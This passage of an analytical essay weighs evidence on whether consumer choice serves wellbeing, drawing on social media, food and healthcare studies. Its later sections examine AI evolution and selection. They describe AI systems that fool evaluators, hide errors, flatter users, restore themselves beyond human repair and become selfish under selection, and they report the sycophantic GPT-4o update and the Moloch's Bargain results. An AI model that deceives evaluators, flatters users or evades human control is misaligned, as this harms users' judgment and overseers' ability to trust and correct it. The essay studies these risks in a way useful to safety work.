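Natural selection shaped human preferences to increase reproduction, but that doesn't determine whether satisfying them is good for people. A taste for ripe fruit helped our ancestors reproduce and also kept them healthy. Burnham and Phelan therefore go too far when they conclude from the origin of preferences that an economics built on them reveals little about how well a society is doing. Their objection is much stronger for products that appeal to an old desire without providing whatever made it useful. The only way to identify such products is to compare what people choose with how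 they fare afterward.

### Paying people to leave social media

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They asked 2,743 users how much they would have to be paid to give it up for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. They then randomly chose some of the users who would accept $102 or less, paid them to stay off Facebook, and compared them with the rest of that group.

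The people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family, watched more television alone and knew less about the news. Their self-reported wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 54th percentile. Many of them had demanded a substantial payment to give up something that seems to have made them slightly less happy.

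Two much larger experiments before the 2020 election found smaller effects. According to NDTV's *36,000 People Quit Social Media For Six Weeks*, 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users took part. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report that staying off the platform for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, though the researchers call these breakdowns exploratory.

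Participants in such experiments know they have left Facebook, so their expectations may influence their answers. A person can also reasonably value news, or photographs of her grandchildren, more than a small improvement in mood. The experiments are stronger evidence that people don't always choose what makes them happiest than that Facebook makes them worse off.

Another experiment tested whether people use social media more than they want to. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) tracked the phones of about 2,000 American adults in 2020. They paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, which fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used social media 12 minutes a day less than others, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on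 their own apps. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89 percent did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day.

From these results, the researchers estimated that people would use social media 31 percent less if they had no self-control problems. The researchers valued the loss from this overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users, beyond anything they pay for it, range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. People can therefore overuse a product and still benefit from it overall.

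### Products people wish did not exist

Those large estimates come from asking what people would need to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, also asked more than 1,000 American college students about leaving together. The students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could determine whether they were paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks.

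| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| The user, when other participants have also been asked to leave for pay | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user was therefore $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had the app, and quitting on her own would have made her another $55 worse off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that including students who didn't use the apps raised the average payment for a shared break to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Students most often mentioned fear of missing out when asked why they kept using a platform they would rather see gone.

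When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, students placed a large positive value on keeping them, and only 5 percent preferred a world without them. This suggests that the students' earlier answers didn't simply reflect a dislike of technology companies or the appeal of a break.

It is less certain how many people are in such a trap. Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay for a shared break, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, 46 percent would pay for a shared break and 57 percent said they would prefer a world without the platform. About half of those who started the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study. The shared break would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students joined, and participants put the chance of this at about 45 percent for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely placed an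 even lower value on the platform's existence, so doubt that enough students would join probably doesn't explain the result.

Status goods can create the same kind of trap. An expensive watch impresses people partly because most of them don't own one, and if everyone at an office buys a watch twice as expensive, nobody gains rank. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 people at the Harvard School of Public Health. About half said they would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000 than $100,000 where others earned $200,000, even though prices would be the same. Far fewer said they would accept less vacation time in order to have more than others.

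Answers about imaginary incomes are weak evidence, but purchases show a similar pattern. A Dutch lottery gives cash to ticket holders in a randomly chosen postal code, and a new BMW to one of them. Peter Kuhn and his colleagues reported in 2011 that people without tickets who lived next door to winners had more cars, or more expensive ones, than other people without tickets. This spending resembles the contest among trees for light, though a car also has practical uses.

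### What people eat when they can eat as much as they like

Food is a harder case for defenders of consumer choice, because people don't need to match what their neighbors eat. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a research hospital for four weeks. The participants ate ultra-processed food, which manufacturers make largely from industrial ingredients and additives, for two weeks and unprocessed food for the other two. The researchers offered them about twice as much food as they needed and matched the meals for calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt.

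People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, and they gained 0.9 kilograms on the first and lost 0.9 kilograms on the second. They rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so they don't seem to have enjoyed the food more on the diet that made them gain weight. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the ingredients for those meals cost $106 a week, compared with $151 for the unprocessed meals.

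Later trials agree only in part, as *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) points out. Nine Japanese men ate 813 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet, but that diet also contained much less fiber. In England, 55 adults spent eight weeks on each of two diets that followed national guidelines. They lost 2.06 percent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05 percent on ultra-processed food. However, 18 percent dropped out while eating the minimally processed diet, and nobody did while eating the ultra-processed one. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* reports that a Danish trial of 43 men found no significant difference in calories eaten, although body weight fell on the minimally processed diet.

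Louie concludes that none of these trials isolates the effect of processing, because the diets differed in other ways. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* interprets much the same evidence as consistently pointing to harm. The two reviews also disagree about which diet in the English trial was better for cholesterol.

Louie is right about the cause, but shoppers gain weight whether processing or softness is responsible. Texture does seem to affect how much people eat. Nutrition Insight's *Ultra-processed food texture can reduce calorie intake, suggests new clinical research* describes a Dutch trial in which people ate 369 fewer calories a day when the texture of their ultra-processed food made them eat more slowly. Manufacturers could therefore make convenient food that people don't overeat. But if shoppers don't notice the difference, a company that made such food would mainly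 sell less of it.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

In health care, the effects of consumer choice depend heavily on what buyers can see. From 2006, patients in England who needed planned treatment could choose among several hospitals, and the government paid each hospital a fixed price per treatment. Hospitals could no longer compete on price, so they had to attract patients by being better or more convenient. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper found that death rates after heart attacks then fell more where hospitals had more competitors, without higher spending. A 10 percent drop in their measure of market concentration was associated with a drop of about 3 percent in these deaths. Zack Cooper and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different methods.

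Critics objected that an ambulance takes heart attack patients to a hospital they didn't choose. The researchers used deaths among these patients as a plausible but indirect sign of how well a hospital was run overall. Patients did choose where to have planned operations, but Giuseppe Moscelli, Hugh Gravelle and Luigi Siciliani found that after the reform, competition led to more emergency readmissions following hip and knee replacements.

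England had tried a different kind of competition in the 1990s, when hospitals negotiated prices with local health authorities and family doctors. These buyers could compare prices and waiting times but had little information about death rates. Propper and her colleagues found that where competition was stronger, waiting times fell and more heart attack patients died. Hospitals had apparently reduced waiting times at the expense of aspects of care that buyers couldn't see.

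American nursing homes are in a similar position. Government programs set most of their prices, but many residents arrive straight from a hospital, often too ill or confused to compare homes. Atul Gupta and his colleagues studied homes bought by private-equity firms, which typically borrow to buy a business and aim to sell it at a profit within several years. Healthier patients tend to go to these homes, which would bias a direct comparison. Since patients usually choose a home nearby, the researchers instead compared patients who lived at different distances from a private-equity home. They estimated that private-equity ownership raised the death rate of short-stay Medicare patients by about 11 percent. Nurse staffing also declined.

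This evidence is about one kind of owner rather than about competition, and English hospitals differ from these homes in other ways, such as being publicly owned. But a study by Ashvin Gandhi, YoungJun Song and Prabhava Upadrashta suggests that competition matters for nursing homes too. After private-equity firms bought nursing homes, registered-nurse staffing tended to rise in highly competitive areas and fall in less competitive ones.

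### Learning, reviews and regulators

Buyers can learn from experience. Several weeks after the first Facebook experiment ended, the people who had left were still using the app about a fifth less than the others, and they valued it less than before. But without the experiment, most of them would probably not have tried a month away. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2021), the phone study, found that people pay little attention to how habits form and only partly recognize their own lack of self-control. Learning works best for things people buy often and can judge quickly, such as bread. It does little for a family that chooses a nursing home once, and a student who understands the TikTok trap will still miss out if she quits while others stay.

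Reviews let people learn from strangers. Michael Luca found that an extra star on Yelp raised the revenue of independent restaurants in Seattle by 5 to 9 percent, so good cooks gained customers they might otherwise have missed. Sellers can also buy fake reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers bought them, and found that ratings and sales rose at first. After the sellers stopped, the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many buyers felt cheated. These reviews eventually exposed bad products, but only after people had bought them.

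Many purchases improve lives, as a washing machine does for someone who used to wash clothes by hand. There is also evidence that having more money to spend helps in general. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after their wins. Those who won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than those who won small ones, and the difference did not fade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. This is better evidence than the famous 1978 study of 22 winners, and it counts against the idea that buying things only satisfies evolved cravings.

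Regulators also make mistakes, and companies may persuade them to keep rivals out. Many American states require anyone building a hospital or nursing home to show that the area needs one, and existing facilities can object. Such laws can weaken the competition that seems to have improved care in England. A bad law may also last for decades, much longer than it takes a customer to switch restaurants.

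But regulators can sometimes act on information that shoppers don't have. Industrial trans fats keep baked goods fresh but raise the risk of heart disease, and people can't taste whether a cookie contains them. Denmark restricted them in 2003. Brandon Restrepo and Matthias Rieger compared Denmark with a weighted average of similar countries and estimated that the restriction prevented about 14 deaths from cardiovascular disease per 100,000 people each year.

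## Whether natural selection applies to AI systems

AI systems already help develop their successors, whereas cookies don't help design new recipes. Developers copy the versions that succeed and retire the rest, much as companies keep or drop cookies in response to shoppers and regulators. Some researchers conclude that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Others think these systems are more like farm animals, which people breed for their own purposes.

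### Hendrycks's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of the worry in his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution." He imagined minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Those that spend some of their resources on play or friendship leave fewer copies than those that spend everything on work and copying, so much of what makes life worth living could disappear even as the economy grew. Bostrom thought only a single world authority could reliably prevent this.

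Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied similar reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He first argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary, because companies and armies adapt them to different tasks and give them different limits. For example, one firm may tell its system not to break the law, while another tells its own not to get caught. They resemble earlier systems, because developers modify existing ones or reuse designs and training data that worked. They also differ in fitness, which here means how widely people adopt, copy or imitate them.

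That much is hard to dispute, but web browsers meet the same conditions. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome, without much harm to anyone. Hendrycks therefore needs two further premises. The first is that competition will overwhelm developers' safety measures. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that doesn't, so companies will check less and less. The second is that selection tends to favor selfish traits. By "selfish" he means behavior that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, a company will probably keep a system that its daily operations depend on and drop one that is easy to switch off. It may also adopt a system that only appears useful.

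The premise about selfishness is weaker. If people copy the AI systems that treat them best, being kind to people will help a system's design spread, much as caring for chicks helps spread a bird's genes. Hendrycks shows that harmful traits can help an AI system spread, but whether they usually do depends on why people copy one system rather than another.

### Breeding AI like dogs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, small random changes arise in each generation, and offspring inherit them from one or two parents. AI developers instead make changes on purpose, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and borrow ideas from many rivals at once. Boudry and Friederich think these differences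 weaken natural selection. Their point about deliberate changes is a good one, because a developer who expects a change to be dangerous can leave it out. Borrowing is less reassuring, because companies can borrow harmful practices as easily as useful ones.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. According to Human Progress, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders normally put down a dog that attacks people, or at least keep it from mating. Companies, regulators and customers mostly want AI systems to be obedient and helpful, so on this view they are breeding AI for those traits. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

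This reply defeats the claim that selection must make AI selfish, but breeding can still go badly. Muir's way of choosing hens made them gentler, but breeding pugs for the flat faces buyers like has left them struggling to breathe. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a 2026 essay, Boudry himself compares AI bred to hold users' attention with cigarettes designed to be addictive. He blames such harm on human intentions, such as making a profit, rather than on blind evolution. He is right about the cause, but harm such as smokers' lung cancer is no less serious when human intentions cause it.

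### Why breeding for intelligence may be different

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS*. They distinguish breeder selection, the kind Muir practiced on his hens, from ecosystem selection, in which variants spread by their own success. They think AI research is moving from breeder selection toward ecosystem selection. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. As Boudry points out, this is still breeder selection, because people wrote the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

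Müller and colleagues' stronger objection to the comparison with farm animals is that people control cows by being more intelligent than they are, and intelligence is the trait AI developers are breeding for. Farmers could breed cows for milk without losing control of them because giving more milk doesn't make a cow better at escaping. AI may not even need to be more intelligent than people to harm them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Szathmáry's research center, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects without having any intelligence.

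Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This is a weak example, because a chess program can only choose moves, while a general AI system can also learn about the people who test it. His stronger point is that greater ability doesn't by itself create a wish to dominate. Breeding for intelligence may make it harder to control a system that resists, but the claim that the system will resist needs a separate argument.

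The two sides also disagree about what happens when there are many breeders. Anyone can modify an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Even if the developer selected for obedience, a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling. Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners bred plants and animals without a central plan, and that varied breeders should produce varied AI rather than one selfish type. That is plausible if the breeders want different things, but broiler companies all wanted fast growth and all ended up with birds that had bad legs.

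### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray created a small digital ecosystem called Tierra around 1990. He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and put it in a block of computer memory where copying sometimes went wrong. When the memory filled up, a separate routine deleted programs, mostly the oldest ones. The programs therefore competed for memory and processing time, and Ray didn't choose which of them reproduced.

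Programs that Ray had not designed soon evolved. Some were parasites of only 45 instructions. They had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbor's instead, so they could not reproduce alone. But their code was little more than half as long as their hosts', so they could multiply faster. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Others evolved to exploit the parasites, taking over their processing time and using it to copy themselves.

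Tierra shows that selfish programs can evolve without intelligence or anyone's bad intentions. Parasites, which relied on other programs' code to copy themselves, evolved because Ray allowed programs to run one another's code and didn't require them to be useful. If he had deleted every program that couldn't copy itself alone, the parasites would not have spread. Tierra is therefore good evidence about what can happen when no one selects which programs survive, but much weaker evidence about AI systems that companies test and choose.

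### The exchange of 2026

Boudry also argued in a letter to *PNAS*, "Domesticated, not feral," that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close AI is to uncontrolled evolution. They replied in July with *Reply to Boudry* (2026), arguing that uncertainty is no excuse for waiting when some experts think society could collapse. They also point out that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behavior and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails this way once in a million tasks, there is a 90 percent chance that it won't do so in 100,000 tests.

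In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by outward behavior for thousands of years, without understanding genetics. But misjudging an AI system can be more dangerous than misjudging a dog, because a developer may run millions of copies with the same flaw. Boudry's criticism of the precautionary argument is better. He writes that excessive caution has also done harm, as when opposition to nuclear energy led countries to burn more coal and gas, but he allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for special caution.

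Müller and colleagues also worry that AI systems already deceive people. Boudry thinks the systems are only imitating deceptive humans, whose writing they learned from. He argues that a moth with false eyes on its wings has more offspring if it fools a bird, but a language model gains nothing by fooling a user. This may be true of a single conversation, but if developers keep the versions that human evaluators rate most highly, a version that fools the evaluators is more likely to have successors.

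In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but want regulators to be able to measure it. They propose checking whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether changes to it persist, how those changes arise, what selects among them, and which outside resources it can reach. Developers would also keep records of each system's ancestry. Boudry and his critics both want to ban the release of AI that copies itself without supervision. Their main remaining disagreement is over how close such AI is to evolving on its own, which these checks could help settle.

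### Selection under human control

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who feared an AI catastrophe had never produced a mathematical model of it, as researchers had for climate change and epidemics. Several models of AI evolution have appeared since.

In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors, but people remain the breeders because they decide how much computing power each system gets. Successors can differ completely from their parents, and no design recurs. A lineage's long-run success depends on the geometric mean of its average fitness across generations. If a lineage's average fitness alternates between 4 and 1, it grows fourfold every two generations, the same rate as a lineage with a steady fitness of 2. It therefore loses to a lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2, even though the arithmetic mean of 4 and 1 is 2.5.

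Fitness need not rise in this model, because a system may design worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself, fitness approaches the highest level the lineages can reach. What people reward may still differ from what benefits them. Suppose one system earns 8 points from evaluators for real ability, while another earns 7 for ability and 3 more because it hid its errors. The second system gets more computing power because it scores 10. Harris shows that when deception adds to fitness like this, selection increases both ability and deception, even though people control every decision about what to copy.

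Harris suggests rewarding AI systems for objective results, such as their performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of relying on human judgment. This would remove the advantage of flattering an evaluator. But an objective measure can leave out what matters, just as a broiler chicken's weight doesn't reflect the health of its legs.

### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favor AI that helps people even though helping uses up resources. They imagine lineages of AI copies that share a design. In each cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year, a copy either helps people or puts all its resources into making more copies. Helping reduces the number of new copies by a fraction *c*. Each lineage inherits the share *f* of its copies that help.

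If people benefited from this help but supported all AI systems equally, helping would die out, as in the earlier example of helpers and non-helpers.

The result can change if all the copies in a lineage sometimes fail together, which could happen because they share a design and often infrastructure. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem. Suppose that copies can't recover from a shared failure without human help, and that people restore only those that have been helpful. The table uses values from one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, in which helping reduces new copies by 10 percent and each cycle has a 5 percent chance of a shared failure. The last column shows each lineage's size relative to the most successful lineage after 100 cycles, five of them with failures.

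| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal cycle | Growth in a failure | Relative size after 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2.00 | × 0 | 0% |
| 10% | × 1.98 | × 0.1 | 2% |
| 50% | × 1.90 | × 0.5 | 100% |
| All | × 1.80 | × 1.0 | 19% |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure destroys it. The one that always helps comes through every failure intact but loses too much growth in between. If *p* is the chance of a failure, long-run growth depends on

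*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*),

which is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, or one-half in this example. Helping works like insurance, and selection favors only as much of it as the risk justifies.

In practice, people will sometimes restore the wrong systems, and AI systems may learn to restore themselves. Suppose people restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, and a lineage can restore its own copies *a* times as well as people can. The best share then falls to

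*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or to zero if this is negative. If people are right 90 percent of the time and AI can't restore itself, selection favors helping by 38 percent of copies. If AI can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can, the share is 14 percent. Below about 74 percent accuracy, selection favors no helping at all. Even if people never make a mistake, helping disappears once AI can restore itself about half as well as they can.

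People can do better by rewarding helpful systems in normal times too. Helping spreads to the whole lineage if the reward is at least *c*/(2*s* − 1) of a copy's normal output. This is Hamilton's rule with people's accuracy in place of relatedness. At 90 percent accuracy, the reward in the example must be at least 12.5 percent of normal output.

Lo and Zhao expect these conditions to weaken over time. A lineage can spend resources on its own backups instead of on helping people, and once backups offer more protection for the same resources than helping people does, selection favors spending on backups alone. As AI systems multiply, each may also get a smaller share of people's limited capacity for repairs. Checking which systems are helpful also takes effort, and people who don't check can benefit anyway.

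### Whether enough help survives

Selection may favor AI systems that give people some help, but too little to keep them alive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity speeds up human population growth and other AI activity slows it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. Under these assumptions, people need the helpful share of AI activity to stay above a threshold to survive, which is 32 percent in Lo and Zhao's simulations.

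In one simulation, AI depends entirely on people for repairs, and selection favors a helpful share of only 20 percent. The human population shrinks until it can no longer repair many AI systems, so AI collapses and people recover. In another set of simulations, AI can partly restore itself, so it can keep growing while people decline. A larger human population can do more repairs, which makes helping more worthwhile, but AI may become too abundant before the population grows large enough. The human population grew large enough in time in 52 percent of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point. Lo and Zhao describe two runs in detail, and people survived in the one with more early failures, which slowed the growth of AI.

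These figures are not forecasts. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the quantities in their model are hard to estimate, and they assume the harm from unhelpful AI rather than deriving it. They also treat the habit of checking AI as inherited, although a government could require such checks within a year.

The result also depends on the assumption that copies act independently. If all the copies in a lineage behave alike, mixing helping with not helping no longer protects the lineage, and selection favors either always helping or never helping. With the values in the table and 90 percent accuracy, a lineage that always helps does better than one that never helps if neither can restore itself. If both can restore themselves a fifth as well as people can, the lineage that never helps does better. Copies of one model share their weights but work for different users on different tasks, so they probably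 act neither fully independently nor exactly alike.

The model is a partial answer to Cowen, since critics can now dispute particular assumptions, but nobody has tested it against data. Its most useful lesson is that AI systems that depend on people will benefit them only if people can tell which systems are helpful and treat those systems better than the others.

### Whether unconscious intelligence would lose out

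None of these models includes consciousness, so they can't test Verdon's claim that evolution would put unconscious "zombies" at a disadvantage. Selection would remove them only if consciousness helped a system leave more copies. Suppose two AI systems give customers the same answers at the same speed, but only one of them is conscious. Customers have no reason to prefer either, so if consciousness takes extra computing power, the unconscious system will be cheaper to run and will spread. Similarly, the parasites in Tierra did well by losing code they could manage without.

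The best support for Verdon comes from animals. Consciousness probably evolved in them because it made their behavior more flexible, as Ng's argument implies. But this shows at most that consciousness was a good way for brains to become flexible. A computer may become flexible without it, as an airplane flies without flapping its wings. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes how competition could then eliminate consciousness. In this scenario, minds that run on computers hand over one task after another to specialized programs that are more efficient but feel nothing, until no conscious minds remain.

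Intelligent zombies may also be impossible, if any system that processes information in the right way is conscious. Competition would then have no zombies to remove, and Verdon would not need to appeal to evolution. Philosophers have not settled whether this is true. If AI systems are conscious, competition could still be bad for them. Hendrycks warns that it could lock them into endless arms races, in which they might suffer as animals do.

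## What competition for users rewards in AI systems

People often copy one AI system rather than another because users like its answers. Researchers have begun to train AI systems to win an audience's approval and measure what else changes.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the argument of Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They instructed the models to write sales pitches for electronics, speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories, and to stay faithful to the source. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between them. GPT-4o mini played these people, working from short character sketches.

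El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variant of this training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. After the variant, Qwen beat its untrained version in 57.5 percent of comparisons on social media, 53.0 percent in elections and 50.5 percent in sales. Llama won 52.4, 54.9 and 55.9 percent. GPT-4o, a larger model, checked about a thousand messages of each kind for problems:

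| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Speeches with populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Speeches with invented figures | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Posts with invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
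| Posts that encourage unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

El and Zou call the invented figures disinformation. For example, one post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

Nine of the ten rates rose, but some of the increases are tiny. Qwen's posts with invented figures rose from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, while its misleading sales pitches rose only from about 9 to 13. GPT-4o's checks vary too much to measure a change that small. El and Zou ran each check three times, and for Llama's sales pitches, two of the three runs gave 2.54 percent both before and after training. The 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing reported in their abstract therefore comes from a single run. The abstract pairs that rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the gain came from the simpler training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent.

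Llama won about 60 extra sales comparisons out of 1,024, too many to be explained by three or four more misleading pitches. Most of the gain must have come from changes that GPT-4o didn't flag, such as livelier writing or vague praise. If so, a company could filter out the misleading pitches and lose few sales.

The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the character sketches with profiles of age, sex, education, income and place, the trained models won at least as often on average. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased. On average, however, invented figures in speeches did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones, so further training of any kind, rather than competition, may have caused some of the changes.

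Like the simulated customers, the 38 people in a test tended to prefer Llama's trained sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). But they judged only the text and never received a product, so they couldn't return one that failed to match its description or leave a bad review.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

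OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun to reward the model in training for responses like those that users marked with a thumbs-up. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response.

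OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases for it even when user trials looked good. The episode shows that selection by user approval can favor flattery, and that a company can reverse a mistake quickly once it notices. OpenAI noticed because the change was sudden and obvious. A model that became slightly more flattering with each release might not have prompted the same response.

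### Whether users prefer flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three AI systems: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. Choosing the agreeable one isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who has had a bad day may want comfort more than advice.

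The preference for agreement seems to have a limit. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one model under different instructions against a simulated user who kept pushing a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 percent and the most flattering version 8.7 percent. About 400 people also used these versions to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but rated the flattering version no higher than the ordinary one. The quality of their finished emails didn't differ between versions. Competition for good ratings would therefore discourage a company from making its model more accurate in this way, but would not push it toward ever more flattery.

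Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, similarly found that participants considered an especially sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The researchers also sent standard questions to 102 other models. Every model gave more arguments for the user's view than against it, but the imbalance has not grown since 2024.

Some ChatGPT users who noticed its flattery stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). Many users also suspected that OpenAI had made the model agreeable on purpose to keep them engaged.

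### What flattery does to people's judgment

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a study of personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

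Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to apologize or take other steps to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. In a related experiment, people responded similarly to the same written advice whether they thought it came from an AI or a person.

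A friend who never gets an apology may be worse off because of the conversation but has no say in which chatbot the user picks, so the harm is an externality, like the dirty mill's pollution. Users may be worse off too. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of a neutral one. The difference is small, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. But a user who becomes slightly less satisfied with her friends has little reason to suspect the chatbot.

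Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment is the best evidence on the other side. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, which offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings was about 0.81 standard deviations with the chatbot, compared with 1.03 without it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82 percent of whom expected the chatbot to widen this gap. People also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When the chatbot was especially sycophantic, the gap was about as wide as with no chatbot.

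These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a sycophantic AI with a critical one rather than with no AI. Advice biased in the user's favor can still contain useful information, and people may learn to discount the bias. Quarrels may also be harder to advise on than investments, because the user is often the AI's only source of information about what happened. So ordinary chatbots may improve many decisions while still giving worse advice than they could.

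### Models that pass alignment tests

Developers also select models by testing their alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what benefits people or what people intend. Eicher (2026) simulated this selection in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs," and each belief has a test score and a real value, which may be good or bad for the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models with higher scores have more descendants, and real value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the scores.

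If value and score follow a normal distribution centered on zero and have correlation *ρ*, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/2*π*.

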